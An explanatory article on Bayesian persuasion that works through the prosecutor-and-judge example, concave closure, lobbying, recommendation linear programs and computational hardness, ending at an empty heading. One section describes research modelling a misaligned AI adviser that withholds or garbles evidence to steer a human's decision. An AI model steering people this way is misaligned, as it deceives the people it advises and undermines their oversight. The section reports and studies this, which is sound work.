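# Bayesian persuasion: how a sender committed to truthful reports can still steer a rational receiver

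## How can a truthful report steer a rational decision-maker?

Bayesian persuasion is a model from the economics of information in which a sender wants a receiver to take a particular action. He cannot pay her, threaten her or lie to her. He can only choose, in advance and openly, how evidence will reach her. She then sees the result and does what seems best to her. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, which the receiver applies without error. Such a sender can often still change what she does, sometimes by a large amount, even when she knows exactly what he wants (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011, *Bayesian Persuasion*).

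"Bayesian Persuasion" illustrates this with a criminal court. A judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent, and she wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge knows this. The law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation truthfully, and he does. The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning, yet she convicts 60 percent of defendants, knowing that half of those she convicts are innocent.

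### The prosecutor and the judge

The *state* is the fact that matters to the judge's decision, here whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Nobody in the courtroom knows it at the start. The judge's *prior* is her probability of guilt before she hears anything. It is 0.3 here, and the prosecutor shares it. She then sees a *message*, and her *posterior* is her probability of guilt after reading it.

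The prosecutor's only instrument is the *reporting rule*, which economists also call a signal or an experiment. It gives the probability of each message in each state. In court the rule is a plan of investigation, which for Kamenica and Gentzkow includes choices such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The model describes each plan only by its chances of turning up incriminating results about a guilty person and about an innocent one.

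The moves come in this order:

1. The prosecutor picks a reporting rule. Neither he nor the judge knows the state yet, and the judge sees which rule he has picked.
2. The investigation runs and yields a message, with the probabilities that the rule lays down for the true state.
3. The judge reads the message, works out her posterior, and convicts or acquits.

*Commitment* means that once the prosecutor has seen what the investigation finds, he can't hide an unwelcome result or switch to a different investigation.

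The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. If her posterior probability of guilt is μ, convicting gives her μ on average and acquitting gives her 1 − μ, so she convicts once μ reaches 0.5, her *action threshold*. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers.

Two simple investigations serve as benchmarks. If the prosecutor orders one that reveals nothing, the judge's belief that a defendant is guilty stays at 0.3, below her threshold for conviction, so she acquits everyone. If he orders one that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, which is called *full disclosure*, she convicts exactly the 30 percent who are guilty.

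The prosecutor's best rule lies between them. A guilty defendant always produces the message "guilty". An innocent defendant produces "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and all 30 get the message "guilty". Of the 70 who are innocent, 30 get "guilty" as well and 40 get "innocent". The judge knows all this, so when she reads "guilty" she computes

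Pr(guilty | "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

and convicts. When she reads "innocent" her posterior is 0, because no guilty person ever produces that message, and she acquits. Sixty of the hundred messages are "guilty", so she convicts 60 percent.

The prosecutor has in effect ordered a mediocre test. It flags every guilty person and about 43 percent of innocent people, so all its errors are false positives.

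The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) reach the same rule by moving defendants one at a time. Under full disclosure, three guilty defendants are in a bin marked "convict" and seven innocent ones are in a bin marked "acquit". If the prosecutor moves one innocent defendant into the convict bin, three of the four people there are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt for that bin drops from 1 to 3/4, and she still convicts all four. Adding a second innocent defendant lowers it to 3/5, and adding a third lowers it to 3/6, where she is indifferent and convicts all six. A fourth would lower it to 3/7, and she would acquit everyone in the bin, leaving the prosecutor with no convictions, so he stops at three.

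No reporting rule can get the judge to convict more than 60 percent of defendants. She convicts on a message only if at least half of the defendants who produce it are guilty, so at least half of all the defendants she convicts are guilty. Since only 30 in every hundred are guilty, she convicts at most 60. To reach that limit, the prosecutor must never send the "innocent" message for a guilty defendant, and he must send the "guilty" message for just enough innocent defendants to leave the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Under this rule, she is certain of the defendant's innocence when she acquits and indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts.

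The prosecutor gains, even though the judge's beliefs are correct throughout, because her verdict does not change in proportion to her belief. She convicts if her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 and acquits otherwise. Bayes's rule requires her posterior, averaged over the messages, to equal her prior (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3), so the prosecutor cannot make her more suspicious of defendants on average. But the message "guilty" raises her belief by only 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5, and that is enough to change her verdict. The message "innocent" lowers her belief from 0.3 to 0, which does not hurt the prosecutor because she would have acquitted anyway.

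A natural reply is that the judge should discount the report, given that an interested party designed the test. She has already done so. If she took the word "guilty" at face value her posterior would be 1, and the figure of 0.5 is what remains after she has allowed in full for how the prosecutor built the investigation. To discount it further would be a mistake in arithmetic. What she can fairly object to is the design itself, and in this model the design is not hers to choose. (Whether the report does her any good is a separate matter from whether it steers her.)

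The result depends only slightly on the assumption that an indifferent judge convicts. If she acquits instead, the prosecutor can lower the share of innocent people who get a "guilty" message from 3/7 to, for example, 0.42. The judge's posterior after "guilty" is then 0.3/0.594, or about 0.505, so she strictly prefers to convict. The prosecutor gets a conviction in 59.4 percent of cases instead of 60 percent.

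The prosecutor's 60 percent conviction rate depends heavily on the judge knowing his rule. *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) drops that assumption. The sender still commits to a rule, but in private, and the receiver sees only a sample of past cases, each with its message and the truth. In the court example, the judge uses this record to estimate how often defendants reported as "guilty" are guilty. If the prosecutor reports 3/7 of innocent defendants as "guilty", the true proportion is exactly her threshold of 0.5. Even with a very long record, her estimate is then too low about half the time, and she acquits. His conviction rate tends to about 30 percent, the same as under full disclosure. If he lowers 3/7 to 2/5, the proportion rises to about 0.517. A long enough record will almost always show that this is above 0.5, so he convicts close to 58 percent of defendants. As the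 record grows, he can reduce this margin, and Sood and Best prove that his payoff approaches the textbook figure. With a shorter record, the sender uses a different rule, and the prosecutor may have to report fewer innocent people as "guilty" to keep the judge's trust.

The prosecutor may also lack the test he needs. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) state that the prosecutor can choose any investigation, but real prosecutors can choose only from the tests available to them. If the best available test missed one guilty person in ten, it would report only 27 guilty people per hundred defendants as "guilty", and the ceiling argument would cap his conviction rate at 54 percent.

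### Any prior, any threshold

The same argument applies outside the courtroom. Call the state in which the receiver would want to take the sender's preferred action the good state, since it is good for the sender. Let p be her prior probability of that state, and let t be the lowest probability at which she would take the action. Assume that p is below t, since otherwise she would take the action without a report and the sender would have nothing to gain.

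In the good state the sender always sends the favourable message. In the bad state he sends it with some probability z. By Bayes's rule her posterior after a favourable message is

p / (p + z(1 − p)).

He wants z as large as possible, subject to this posterior staying at t or above. Setting it equal to t and solving gives

z = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)).

The favourable message arrives with probability p + z(1 − p), which is how Sood and Best write it too. Put in the value of z and the expression becomes p + p(1 − t)/t, which is simply

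p / t.

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5 the formulas give back z = 3/7 and a conviction rate of 0.6. The ceiling argument also carries over. Among the cases in which she takes the action, the good state must hold at least a fraction t of the time, and the good state has only probability p to go round, so she cannot take the action more often than p/t. (What happens with more states, more actions, or a sender whose own preferences depend on the state needs a more general theorem.)

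Now make the judge more careful. Suppose that she thinks convicting one innocent person is as bad as letting nine guilty people go. She then convicts only when her posterior is at least 0.9. With the prior still at 0.3,

z = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.7) = 1/21,

and she convicts 0.3/0.9, or 33.3 percent. Take 300 defendants to keep the numbers whole. Ninety are guilty, and all of them get the message "guilty". Of the 210 innocent ones, only ten do. She convicts 100 people, 90 of them rightly. An eleventh innocent person behind that message would pull the proportion under 0.9, and she would acquit the lot.

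The table shows how the prosecutor's room shrinks as the threshold rises, with the prior at 0.3 in every row.

| Action threshold | Innocent people who get the message "guilty" | Conviction rate | Excess over full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 30.0 points |
| 0.6 | 28.6% | 50.0% | 20.0 points |
| 0.75 | 14.3% | 40.0% | 10.0 points |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 33.3% | 3.3 points |
| 0.99 | 0.4% | 30.3% | 0.3 points |

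How much the sender steers the receiver depends on the benchmark. Compared with no report at all, the prosecutor's report moves even the judge with the threshold of 0.9 from convicting nobody to convicting one defendant in three. Nearly all of that change comes from information she would have wanted, since full disclosure alone would take her to 30 percent. The prosecutor's choice of rule adds the last 3.3 percentage points. For a sender of this kind, full disclosure is usually the more useful benchmark, because it separates the effect of the facts from the effect of his selection of them. Compared with full disclosure, the sender multiplies the rate of his preferred action by 1/t, whatever the prior, which is a factor of two at a threshold of 0.5 and about 1.11 at 0.9.

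For a given threshold, how often the sender succeeds depends on the receiver's prior. Suppose a judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If she initially believes that 1 percent of defendants are guilty, the best investigation a prosecutor can design leads her to convict 2 percent of them. If she believes that 45 percent are guilty, she convicts 90 percent. Similarly, if a regulator gives a new medicine a one-in-three chance of being good and approves at even odds, the drug company can design a trial that wins approval two times in three. The sender does best with a receiver who was already nearly willing to act, and can do very little with one who starts out far from acting and demands near-certainty.

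Caution here means reluctance to take the action the sender wants. A judge who most feared acquitting the guilty would have a low threshold for conviction. If it were below 0.3, she would convict everyone by default, and the prosecutor would do best not to investigate.

### Truthful, committed, fully disclosing

Much of the air of paradox comes from running together three properties that a report can have separately.

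A message is *truthful* if it was produced exactly as the announced rule prescribes. By that standard the prosecutor is truthful even when the message "guilty" concerns an innocent man. Sood and Best call z the probability of "lying", while Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who honestly reports what he finds under the same rule. The confusion comes from the label "guilty". Suppose the laboratory printed "match" instead. Each match would be real, the judge would know that innocent people match 43 percent of the time, and nobody would have asserted anything false. The rule determines what a message means, and here "guilty" means "half of the people with this result are guilty". A judge who did not know the rule and took the word in its everyday sense could be deceived, but the judge in the model knows the rule.

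*Commitment* means that the prosecutor chooses his reporting rule before he sees the result and can't change it afterward. If he could see the result first and then say whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and go back to acquitting everyone. So something has to hold him to his rule, and Kamenica and Gentzkow point to several things that can. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and he will disclose the unfavourable evidence voluntarily. A company that wants a drug approved has to submit its trial design to the Food and Drug Administration beforehand, and departing from the design invalidates the study. A school that publishes a coarse grading scale similarly commits itself to limiting what its grades reveal.

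A rule provides *full disclosure* if its messages always reveal the state. The prosecutor's rule does not, even though he passes on everything he learns, because he arranged not to learn very much. The 2009 paper defines "honest" mechanisms, in which the sender must tell the truth and the whole truth, and contrasts them with older models in which he merely may not tell an explicit lie. It then splits the prosecutor's commitment into a commitment to remain imperfectly informed and a commitment to hand over whatever he does find. A judge who checked only the second commitment would find the file complete, even though the prosecutor had already steered the decision by choosing which questions the investigation would leave open.

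Kamenica and Gentzkow also note that the same mathematics can be read in two ways. In one, the rule is a choice of test, and the sender ends up knowing no more than the receiver. In the other, it is a disclosure rule, and the sender knows the state but has committed to reporting it through a fixed and possibly random filter. For example, a school has seen every exam script but prints only a letter, and a rating agency knows more about a hospital than its score conveys. The theory treats the two readings as one case because the receiver's posteriors and decisions are identical, but ordinary moral judgment may distinguish them. A prosecutor who orders a crude test seems to be doing something different from one who knows that the defendant is innocent, tosses a weighted coin under a published procedure, and reports "guilty". Under the second reading, "truthful" means much less than it does in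 everyday speech, and a neutral label such as "grade B" would describe the message more fairly.

A receiver who knows that an adviser is truthful, or even that his rule is fixed, still doesn't know how much of the state the adviser's messages reveal. An investigation that returns the same message about everyone can be truthful and committed, yet it conveys no information. Full disclosure also doesn't require commitment, since a witness who knows what happened can volunteer all of it without having committed to do so.

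### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind Bayesian persuasion predates the term. Between 1965 and 1968, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on negotiations in which neither side was sure of the other's arsenal. Their papers were published together decades later in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann, 1995). *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) describes a main theme of that work: US forces would reveal what they knew by using it, which could be disastrous in the long run. To study this, Aumann and Maschler analyzed an infinitely repeated game in which only one of the two players knows which game they are playing. Since the early rounds don't affect a player's long-run average payoff, the informed player can use his first moves to signal without lowering that payoff.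 He can lead his opponent to any set of posteriors that averages out to the prior. Game theorists call this the splitting lemma, and the prosecutor's split of 0.3 into 0 and 0.5 is an instance of it.

The two problems are similar but not identical. Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state before he acts and cannot bind himself to a rule, so he can use only signals he still wants to send once he knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow wrote that the equilibrium concept in the older work implicitly allows for commitment, which Forges calls disputable. She also points out that the hard part of the older result was showing that the informed player cannot guarantee himself more than the formula gives, a difficulty that does not arise in persuasion.

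In *A Theory of Influence* (2005), published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* as *Influence through ignorance* (2007), Brocas and Carrillo model a leader who has no private information. Evidence arrives in public, one piece at a time, and the leader can only decide when to stop collecting it. Their examples are a committee chair who can keep a discussion going or call the vote, a president who picks the date of an election, and a newspaper that can leave its reporters in a country or bring them home. They call what the leader gains from this control "rents of public ignorance".

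A leader can steer a decision-maker just by choosing when the committee stops hearing evidence. Consider a version of their model with two actions, in which each piece of evidence is small and free and the leader stops as soon as the decision-maker's belief that the state is good reaches her threshold t. If the state is good, her belief eventually reaches t. If it is bad, a lucky run of evidence may still carry her belief to t, but otherwise it sinks towards 0. Her final belief is therefore t or 0, and since its average must equal her prior p, the leader gets his way with probability p/t. The prosecutor achieves the same probability by designing a test.

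Rayo and Segal (2010), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, studied a sender who draws prospects that vary in profit to him and relevance to the receiver. He usually earns most by disclosing in part. He sends the same message for relevant but less profitable prospects ("baits") and profitable but less relevant ones ("switches"), and the receiver accepts both. In the court example, the guilty defendants are the bait. Kamenica and Gentzkow's contribution, published in the *American Economic Review* in October 2011, was to set up the question for any finite set of states and very general actions and preferences, and to give a method for finding the sender's best rule.

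### An adviser whose rule is fixed

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model a misaligned AI system as a sender in the same kind of persuasion problem. The system observes the state, the human has only a prior and a message, and the system may withhold or garble evidence to steer the human's decision. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) instead treats advice from current language models as cheap talk, on the grounds that they usually give advice after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a reporting policy that an outsider has verified. In cheap talk, the adviser is free to choose each message for its effect on the reader.

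An AI adviser could be required to fix and publish its reporting rule before it sees the case, with every message checked against the rule. This would prevent it from changing how it reports after seeing the case. But if the adviser has a stake in the decision and also chooses the rule, it might still steer the decision through that choice. The prosecutor chose his rule publicly, before he knew anything about the defendant, and the judge still convicted twice as many people as she would have with the full facts.

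## When does a sender gain from choosing the reporting rule, and which rule is best?

The ceiling p/t applies when there are two states and two actions and the sender wants the same action whatever the truth. It does not cover many other senders, such as a lobbyist who wants a policy somewhat stronger than the facts warrant, or a dealer whose car suits some customers better than others. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle all such cases by having the sender first choose which beliefs the receiver might end up with, then work back to a reporting rule that produces them.

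### Choosing beliefs instead of reports

There are finitely many states, and state ω has prior probability μ₀(ω). The receiver picks an action a, which gives her a payoff u(a, ω) and gives the sender v(a, ω), so either party's preferences may depend on the state. The reporting rule sends message s in state ω with probability π(s|ω). The receiver's posterior after that message is μₛ, which now gives a probability for every state. She takes the action that maximises her expected payoff under μₛ, and she still breaks ties in the sender's favour.

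Let τₛ be the overall probability of message s. Bayes's rule gives

μₛ(ω) = π(s|ω) μ₀(ω) / τₛ.

If we multiply both sides by τₛ and sum over all messages, the right-hand side becomes μ₀(ω) times the sum of π(s|ω). That sum is 1 because the rule sends some message in every state. So the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of weighted posteriors with this property *Bayes-plausible*.

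Bayes's rule imposes no other restriction. To see why, start from any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors μₛ with weights τₛ, and define a rule by

π(s|ω) = μₛ(ω) τₛ / μ₀(ω).

1. This is a proper reporting rule. None of its entries is negative, and in each state they add up to 1, since the sum of μₛ(ω)τₛ over the messages is μ₀(ω).
2. Message s arrives with the intended probability. Multiplying π(s|ω) by μ₀(ω) and adding over the states gives τₛ times the sum of μₛ(ω), which is τₛ.
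3. The receiver ends up with the intended belief, because Bayes's rule applied to message s returns μₛ(ω)τₛ/τₛ, or μₛ(ω).

Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and a prosecutor wants the judge to end up believing that it is either 0.2 or 0.8. These beliefs average to the prior only if 0.8 has weight 1/6. By the formula, the prosecutor must then send the "high" message with probability 0.8 × (1/6)/0.3 = 4/9 when the defendant is guilty, and with probability 0.2 × (1/6)/0.7 = 1/21 when the defendant is innocent.

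This analysis assumes that the sender can produce evidence as precise as he likes. When he can't, Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the state as the result of the most informative test he has. Choosing a rule then means choosing how much the receiver learns about that result.

### Reading the best rule off a graph

Let v̂(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver acts on belief μ and μ is correct. In the court example, the graph of v̂ against the judge's probability of guilt is a step. The payoff is 0 when the probability is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

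Any straight line joining two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior, represents a reporting rule. The horizontal positions of the points are the two posteriors the rule produces. The line's height at the prior is the sender's average payoff, because the same weights that average the posteriors to the prior also average the payoffs. The sender wants the line that is highest at the prior. The greatest heights achievable at each possible prior trace out the *concave closure*, written V, which is the lowest concave curve lying on or above v̂. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph.

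Over the prosecutor's step, the string runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and is then flat. So V(μ) is 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 afterwards, which gives 0.6 at the prior of 0.3. The prosecutor should aim for the posteriors at the ends of the sloping piece, 0 and 0.5. Since 0.3 is three-fifths of the way from 0 to 0.5, the posterior 0 gets weight 0.4 and the posterior 0.5 gets weight 0.6. With these weights, the recovery formula again gives 3/7 as the share of innocent defendants who are convicted.

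The graph can also be used for cases that p/t does not cover. Suppose the judge convicts on a lesser charge when her belief is at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and on the full charge when it is 0.8 or more. A full conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor and a lesser one 0.6. The string now bends at (0.4, 0.6) and again at (0.8, 1). With a prior of 0.3, he chooses a test that produces posteriors of 0 and 0.4. His expected payoff is 0.45, and the judge never convicts on the full charge. If a lesser conviction is worth only 0.3 to him, the line from (0, 0) to (0.8, 1) passes above the point for the lesser charge. He then chooses a more demanding test, with posteriors of 0 and 0.8. His expected payoff is 0.375, and the judge never convicts on the lesser charge.

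The sender gains from choosing the rule exactly when V(μ₀) is greater than v̂(μ₀), that is, when the string lies above the graph at the prior. The string touches the graph at each posterior that a best rule produces, so once the message is in, the sender cannot gain from ordering another test, whatever the first test showed.

### When there is something to gain

Nobody can draw the graph when there are more than three states, so Kamenica and Gentzkow also give conditions on the preferences. The first is that there is *information the sender would share*, meaning that for some belief μ, a sender who privately held μ would rather have the receiver act on it than on her prior. Without such a belief, no message leads to an action he prefers to her default, so he gains nothing by sending one. When his payoff does not depend on the state, the condition holds unless her default action is already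 his favourite.

The other condition is that the receiver prefers her default action by enough that a small change in her belief does not change what she does. Together, the two conditions guarantee that the sender can gain. He picks a belief he would share and designs his report to produce it occasionally. The rest of the time, the report moves her belief slightly the opposite way, too little to change her action. For example, a prosecutor could order a test that proves guilt in 1.4 percent of cases and otherwise lowers the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.29. She still acquits at 0.29, so he gains a few convictions and loses none. Other tests would serve him better, but even this one is better for him than providing no information.

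If the receiver has a finite list of actions, the margin exists at almost every prior, because she is exactly indifferent only at rare borderline beliefs. If she sets something continuous, such as a tax rate, any news changes her choice a little, so the argument fails. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn that the gain may become arbitrarily small as the list of actions grows.

The sender usually still gains from choosing the rule, though. In *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022) studied a receiver who picks a number and has a single best choice at every belief. In this setting, the sender always has an optimal rule in which no message covers more than two states. Under a further condition, which rules out certain coincidences between the two parties' payoffs, every optimal rule has this form. Silence amounts to one message covering every state, so under that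 condition it is never optimal when there are three or more states. Rules of this form can pair very different states. Kolotilin and colleagues cite Goldstein and Leitner's model of bank stress tests, in which the regulator gives one result to the weakest banks it wants funded and the very strongest, another to the next weakest and the next strongest, and so on inwards.

### Silence, full disclosure and partial disclosure

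The curvature of v̂ determines the extreme cases, where the best rule is either silence or full disclosure. For example, an investor puts a share of her savings into a fund equal to her probability that the fund is sound, and her prior is 0.3. If the manager's payoff is the square root of that share, v̂ is concave, so each extra bit of investment is worth less to him than the last. Silence gives him √0.3, about 0.55. Full disclosure gives him 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.3. Any informative reporting rule spreads her beliefs around 0.3, and because v̂ is concave, he loses more from the low beliefs than he gains from the high ones, so silence is best.

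If his payoff is the square of the share, the curve is convex and everything turns round. Silence gives 0.09 and full disclosure gives 0.3. Partial disclosure cannot be best either, because he could take any belief short of certainty, split it further, and raise his average. (If his payoff is simply proportional to the share, every rule earns him 0.3 and he has no reason to care.)

Most curves are neither concave nor convex throughout, and a common shape is an S, convex at low beliefs and concave at high ones. When the state can lie anywhere on a scale and the sender's payoff is an S-shaped function of the expected state alone, the best rule is "upper censorship". The sender reveals the exact state if it falls below some cutoff, and otherwise reports only that it is above the cutoff.

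### Certain when she refuses, indifferent when she agrees

Under the prosecutor's rule, the judge was certain the defendant was innocent when she acquitted, and indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features are general.

Suppose the sender likes one action least in every state. If a best rule leads the receiver to take that action, she is certain that it is right for her. Otherwise, the message that led her to it would cover some state in which another action is better for her. The sender could report that state with a separate message and get a better action there. He would lose nothing in the other states, because she was already taking the action he likes least.

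When the receiver takes an action that is best for the sender, or when her posterior does not rule out any state, she is indifferent between that action and another. Otherwise the sender could, as in court, mix some less favourable cases into the message and she would still comply. When the sender's payoff depends on the state, there are exceptions in which he happens to be indifferent too, but a slight change in his payoff removes them.

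Car sales show both features with more than two states. Suppose 900 customers come to a showroom. For 300 of them the car is worth 1, for another 300 it is worth 0.5, and for the rest it is worth nothing, but nobody knows in advance who is in which group. Each customer buys if her expected value is at least 0.8. With no information she expects 0.5 and leaves. The dealer's best test drive gives the "buy" message to all 300 customers for whom the car is worth 1 and to 200 of those for whom it is worth 0.5. Their average value is (300 + 100)/500 = 0.8, so all 500 buy, though each is indifferent between buying and leaving. The other 400 learn that the car is worth at most 0.5 to them, so they are certain that they should not buy, even though they may not know their exact value.

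Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a simpler graph, which plots the dealer's payoff against the customer's *expected* value, correctly shows whether the sender can gain but gives only an upper limit on how much he can get. In this example, the string stretched over that graph runs from (0, 0) to (0.8, 1). Its height at 0.5 is 0.625, which would mean sales to 62.5 percent of customers, but the dealer can reach only 500 out of 900, or 55.6 percent. To reach the higher figure, everyone who leaves would need an expected value of 0, and 100 middling customers are among them.

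If the receiver has private information, or the sender is unsure of her preferences, he can average v̂ over what he doesn't know and take the concave closure of the result. Averaging smooths the jumps in v̂, so the sender no longer has a precise threshold to aim for, and the receiver need not be indifferent when she agrees.

### The lobbyist's study

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the method to a lobbying group that commissions a study to influence a politician. The state ω, between 0 and 1, is the policy that would be best for society. The politician wants to match it, with payoff −(a − ω)², so she sets the policy at her expected value of ω. The lobbyist wants the policy to be

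a* = αω + (1 − α)ω*,

where ω* is a fixed target above 1 and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight he puts on the truth. His payoff is −(a − a*)². The politician sees the design of the study, and the lobbyist can't falsify its findings.

Write m for the politician's expected value of ω after she reads the study. Substituting a = m into the lobbyist's payoff and taking expectations gives four terms:

(2α − 1)m² + 2(1 − α)²ω*m − α²E[ω²] − (1 − α)²ω*².

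Bayes plausibility fixes the average of m at the prior mean and the average of E[ω²] at its prior value. The study therefore cannot change the average of any term except the one in m². The average of m² equals the square of the prior mean plus the variance of m, so the lobbyist chooses the study that maximizes (2α − 1) times the variance of the politician's estimate. If α is above 1/2, he wants that variance as large as possible and commissions a study that reveals everything. If α is below 1/2, he wants no variance and commissions no study. At exactly 1/2, he is indifferent among all studies.

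The target ω* has dropped out. The table shows this for a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Weight on the truth (α) | Fixed target (ω*) | Lobbyist's average loss under silence | Lobbyist's average loss under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 3.77 | 3.62 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 57.77 | 57.92 |

With α at 0.8, disclosure reduces his loss by 0.15 whether his target is 2 or 10. With α at 0.2, it increases his loss by 0.15 in both cases. An extreme target makes him unhappy with any policy the politician might choose, but he can't reduce that unhappiness by choosing a different study, because no study can shift her estimate on average. The value of disclosure to him depends on whether, and how much, he wants policy to respond to the facts.

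Silence can be best here even though Kolotilin and colleagues found it rarely optimal with three or more states. Their condition excludes coincidences like this one, where the gain from a slightly higher policy is a linear function of the state for both the lobbyist and the politician.

The model predicts either a fully revealing study or no study, but industry-funded research is often said to lean towards the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest several explanations: the intended audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyist may be able to distort results afterwards, or real payoffs may have a different shape from those in the model. The last explanation is easy to believe, because a politician may vote yes or no instead of choosing a point on a scale. The lobbyist is then in the same position as the prosecutor and gains from a one-sided study.

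### Why closer interests can mean less disclosure

The lobbyist discloses more as his interests move closer to the politician's, but the opposite happens in court. When the judge's threshold for conviction falls, her interests move closer to the prosecutor's, and his best test becomes less informative because it flags more innocent people as "guilty".

Greater alignment thus affects disclosure in two opposing ways. The sender gains more from informing a receiver who responds to the facts roughly as he would, which favours disclosure. But she is also easier to sway, so he can get what he wants while telling her less. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that greater alignment never lowers the sender's payoff from his best rule, though it can lower his gain over silence. With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.31, the best test raises the prosecutor's conviction rate from zero to nearly 97 percent.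 If the threshold falls to 0.3, the judge convicts everyone without a test, so a test adds nothing.

Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, studied which changes reliably lead to more disclosure. Greater convexity of the sender's payoff curve ought to help. They defined it loosely, requiring only that the new curve lie on or below the straight line between two of its points wherever the old one does. With two states, such a change always leads the sender to a rule at least as informative as before. With more states, it guarantees only that the new rule is not strictly less informative, since each rule may reveal something that the other hides. The change guarantees more disclosure for every prior only if the original curve meets a demanding condition on its shape. If the sender's payoff depends on more than one average, such as both the mean and the spread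 of the receiver's beliefs, that curve must be concave or convex throughout. Curello and Sinander also proved that, among priors spread smoothly over the whole range of states, no change in the prior increases disclosure for every payoff curve.

Whether a sender discloses more when his interests move closer to the receiver's therefore depends on the shape of his payoff and often on the prior, so an outsider can't predict it from the change in interests alone.

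### Recommendations instead of evidence

A sender needs no more messages than the receiver has actions. If two messages both lead the judge to convict, the sender can merge them into one that reads "convict". Conviction was best for her after each original message, so it is still best after the merged one. A reporting rule then becomes a list of recommendations she is willing to follow.

This makes the search for the best rule a *linear program*, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. In the program that Dughmi and Xu (2015) give in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, the variables are the probabilities of recommending each action in each state. These must be non-negative and add up to 1 in each state. *Obedience constraints* also require that following each recommendation gives the receiver at least as high an expected payoff as any other action would.

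In the court example, let x be the probability of recommending conviction when the defendant is guilty and y the probability when he is innocent. The prosecutor maximises 0.3x + 0.7y. The judge obeys "convict" if 0.3x ≥ 0.7y, and "acquit" if 0.7(1 − y) ≥ 0.3(1 − x). The solution is x = 1 and y = 3/7. The constraint on "convict" then holds with equality, so the judge is indifferent when that is the recommendation.

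Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that assigns a value to each constraint of the first. Kolotilin and colleagues interpret the values for the states as what each state is worth to the sender. In the court example, a guilty defendant is worth 2 because he is convicted himself and lets the sender get one innocent defendant convicted with the same message. An innocent defendant is worth 0 because his conviction takes a place that another innocent defendant could have filled. With 0.3 guilty defendants per case, the total is again 0.6.

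The argument for merging messages assumes that the receiver always takes her best action. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) allows her to take any nearly best action. Then, even with two actions and three states, the best rule in which each message recommends a single action can give the sender half the payoff that a richer set of messages would.

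### How hard is the best rule to compute?

A small linear program is easy to solve, but the number of states can become very large. An adviser who recommends one of 20 funds, each poor, fair or good, faces 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion.

Dughmi and Xu use a small version of this problem to show that partial disclosure can be better for the sender than either full disclosure or silence. Each of two stocks is equally likely to be of type L, M or H, independently of the other. An investor cares about short-term returns, which are 0 for L, slightly above 1 for M, and 2 for H. Her adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for M and 0 for L and H. If he reveals both types, she picks an H whenever there is one, and his expected payoff is 1/3. If he reveals nothing, it is also 1/3. His best rule recommends the M stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise recommends a stock at random.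 She follows the advice because the recommended stock has a slightly higher expected short-term return than the other. She then holds an M whenever one exists, which raises his expected payoff to 5/9.

The difficulty of the general problem depends on how the options relate to one another. If their payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, as with these stocks, Dughmi and Xu give an algorithm that finds the best rule in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The algorithm uses auction theory, with the options as bidders and the recommendation as the item for sale. A simpler scheme labels each option "high" or "low" independently of the others, and gives the sender at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the payoff from the best rule when payoffs are not negative.

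If the options are independent but have different distributions, computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle, a task for which nobody knows an efficient method. Dughmi and Xu left open whether a sender could draw the right recommendation case by case without computing the rule's expected payoff.

This hardness gives the receiver little protection. Dughmi and Xu show that a sender needs only a supply of sample cases, however the options are related. He mixes the real case in with the samples, solves the linear program for that collection, and sends the recommendation it assigns to the real case. His payoff comes within ε of the best, and the receiver loses at most ε by obeying. Their proof requires a polynomial but large number of samples, about 45 million for two options and ε = 0.1. Even with two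 actions and two states, no fixed number of samples lets him guarantee both that the receiver loses nothing by obeying and that his own payoff is reasonably close to the best.

*Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) studies a sender who has fewer messages than actions to recommend, and gives an efficient method when the options are symmetric.

### Finding the rule by trial

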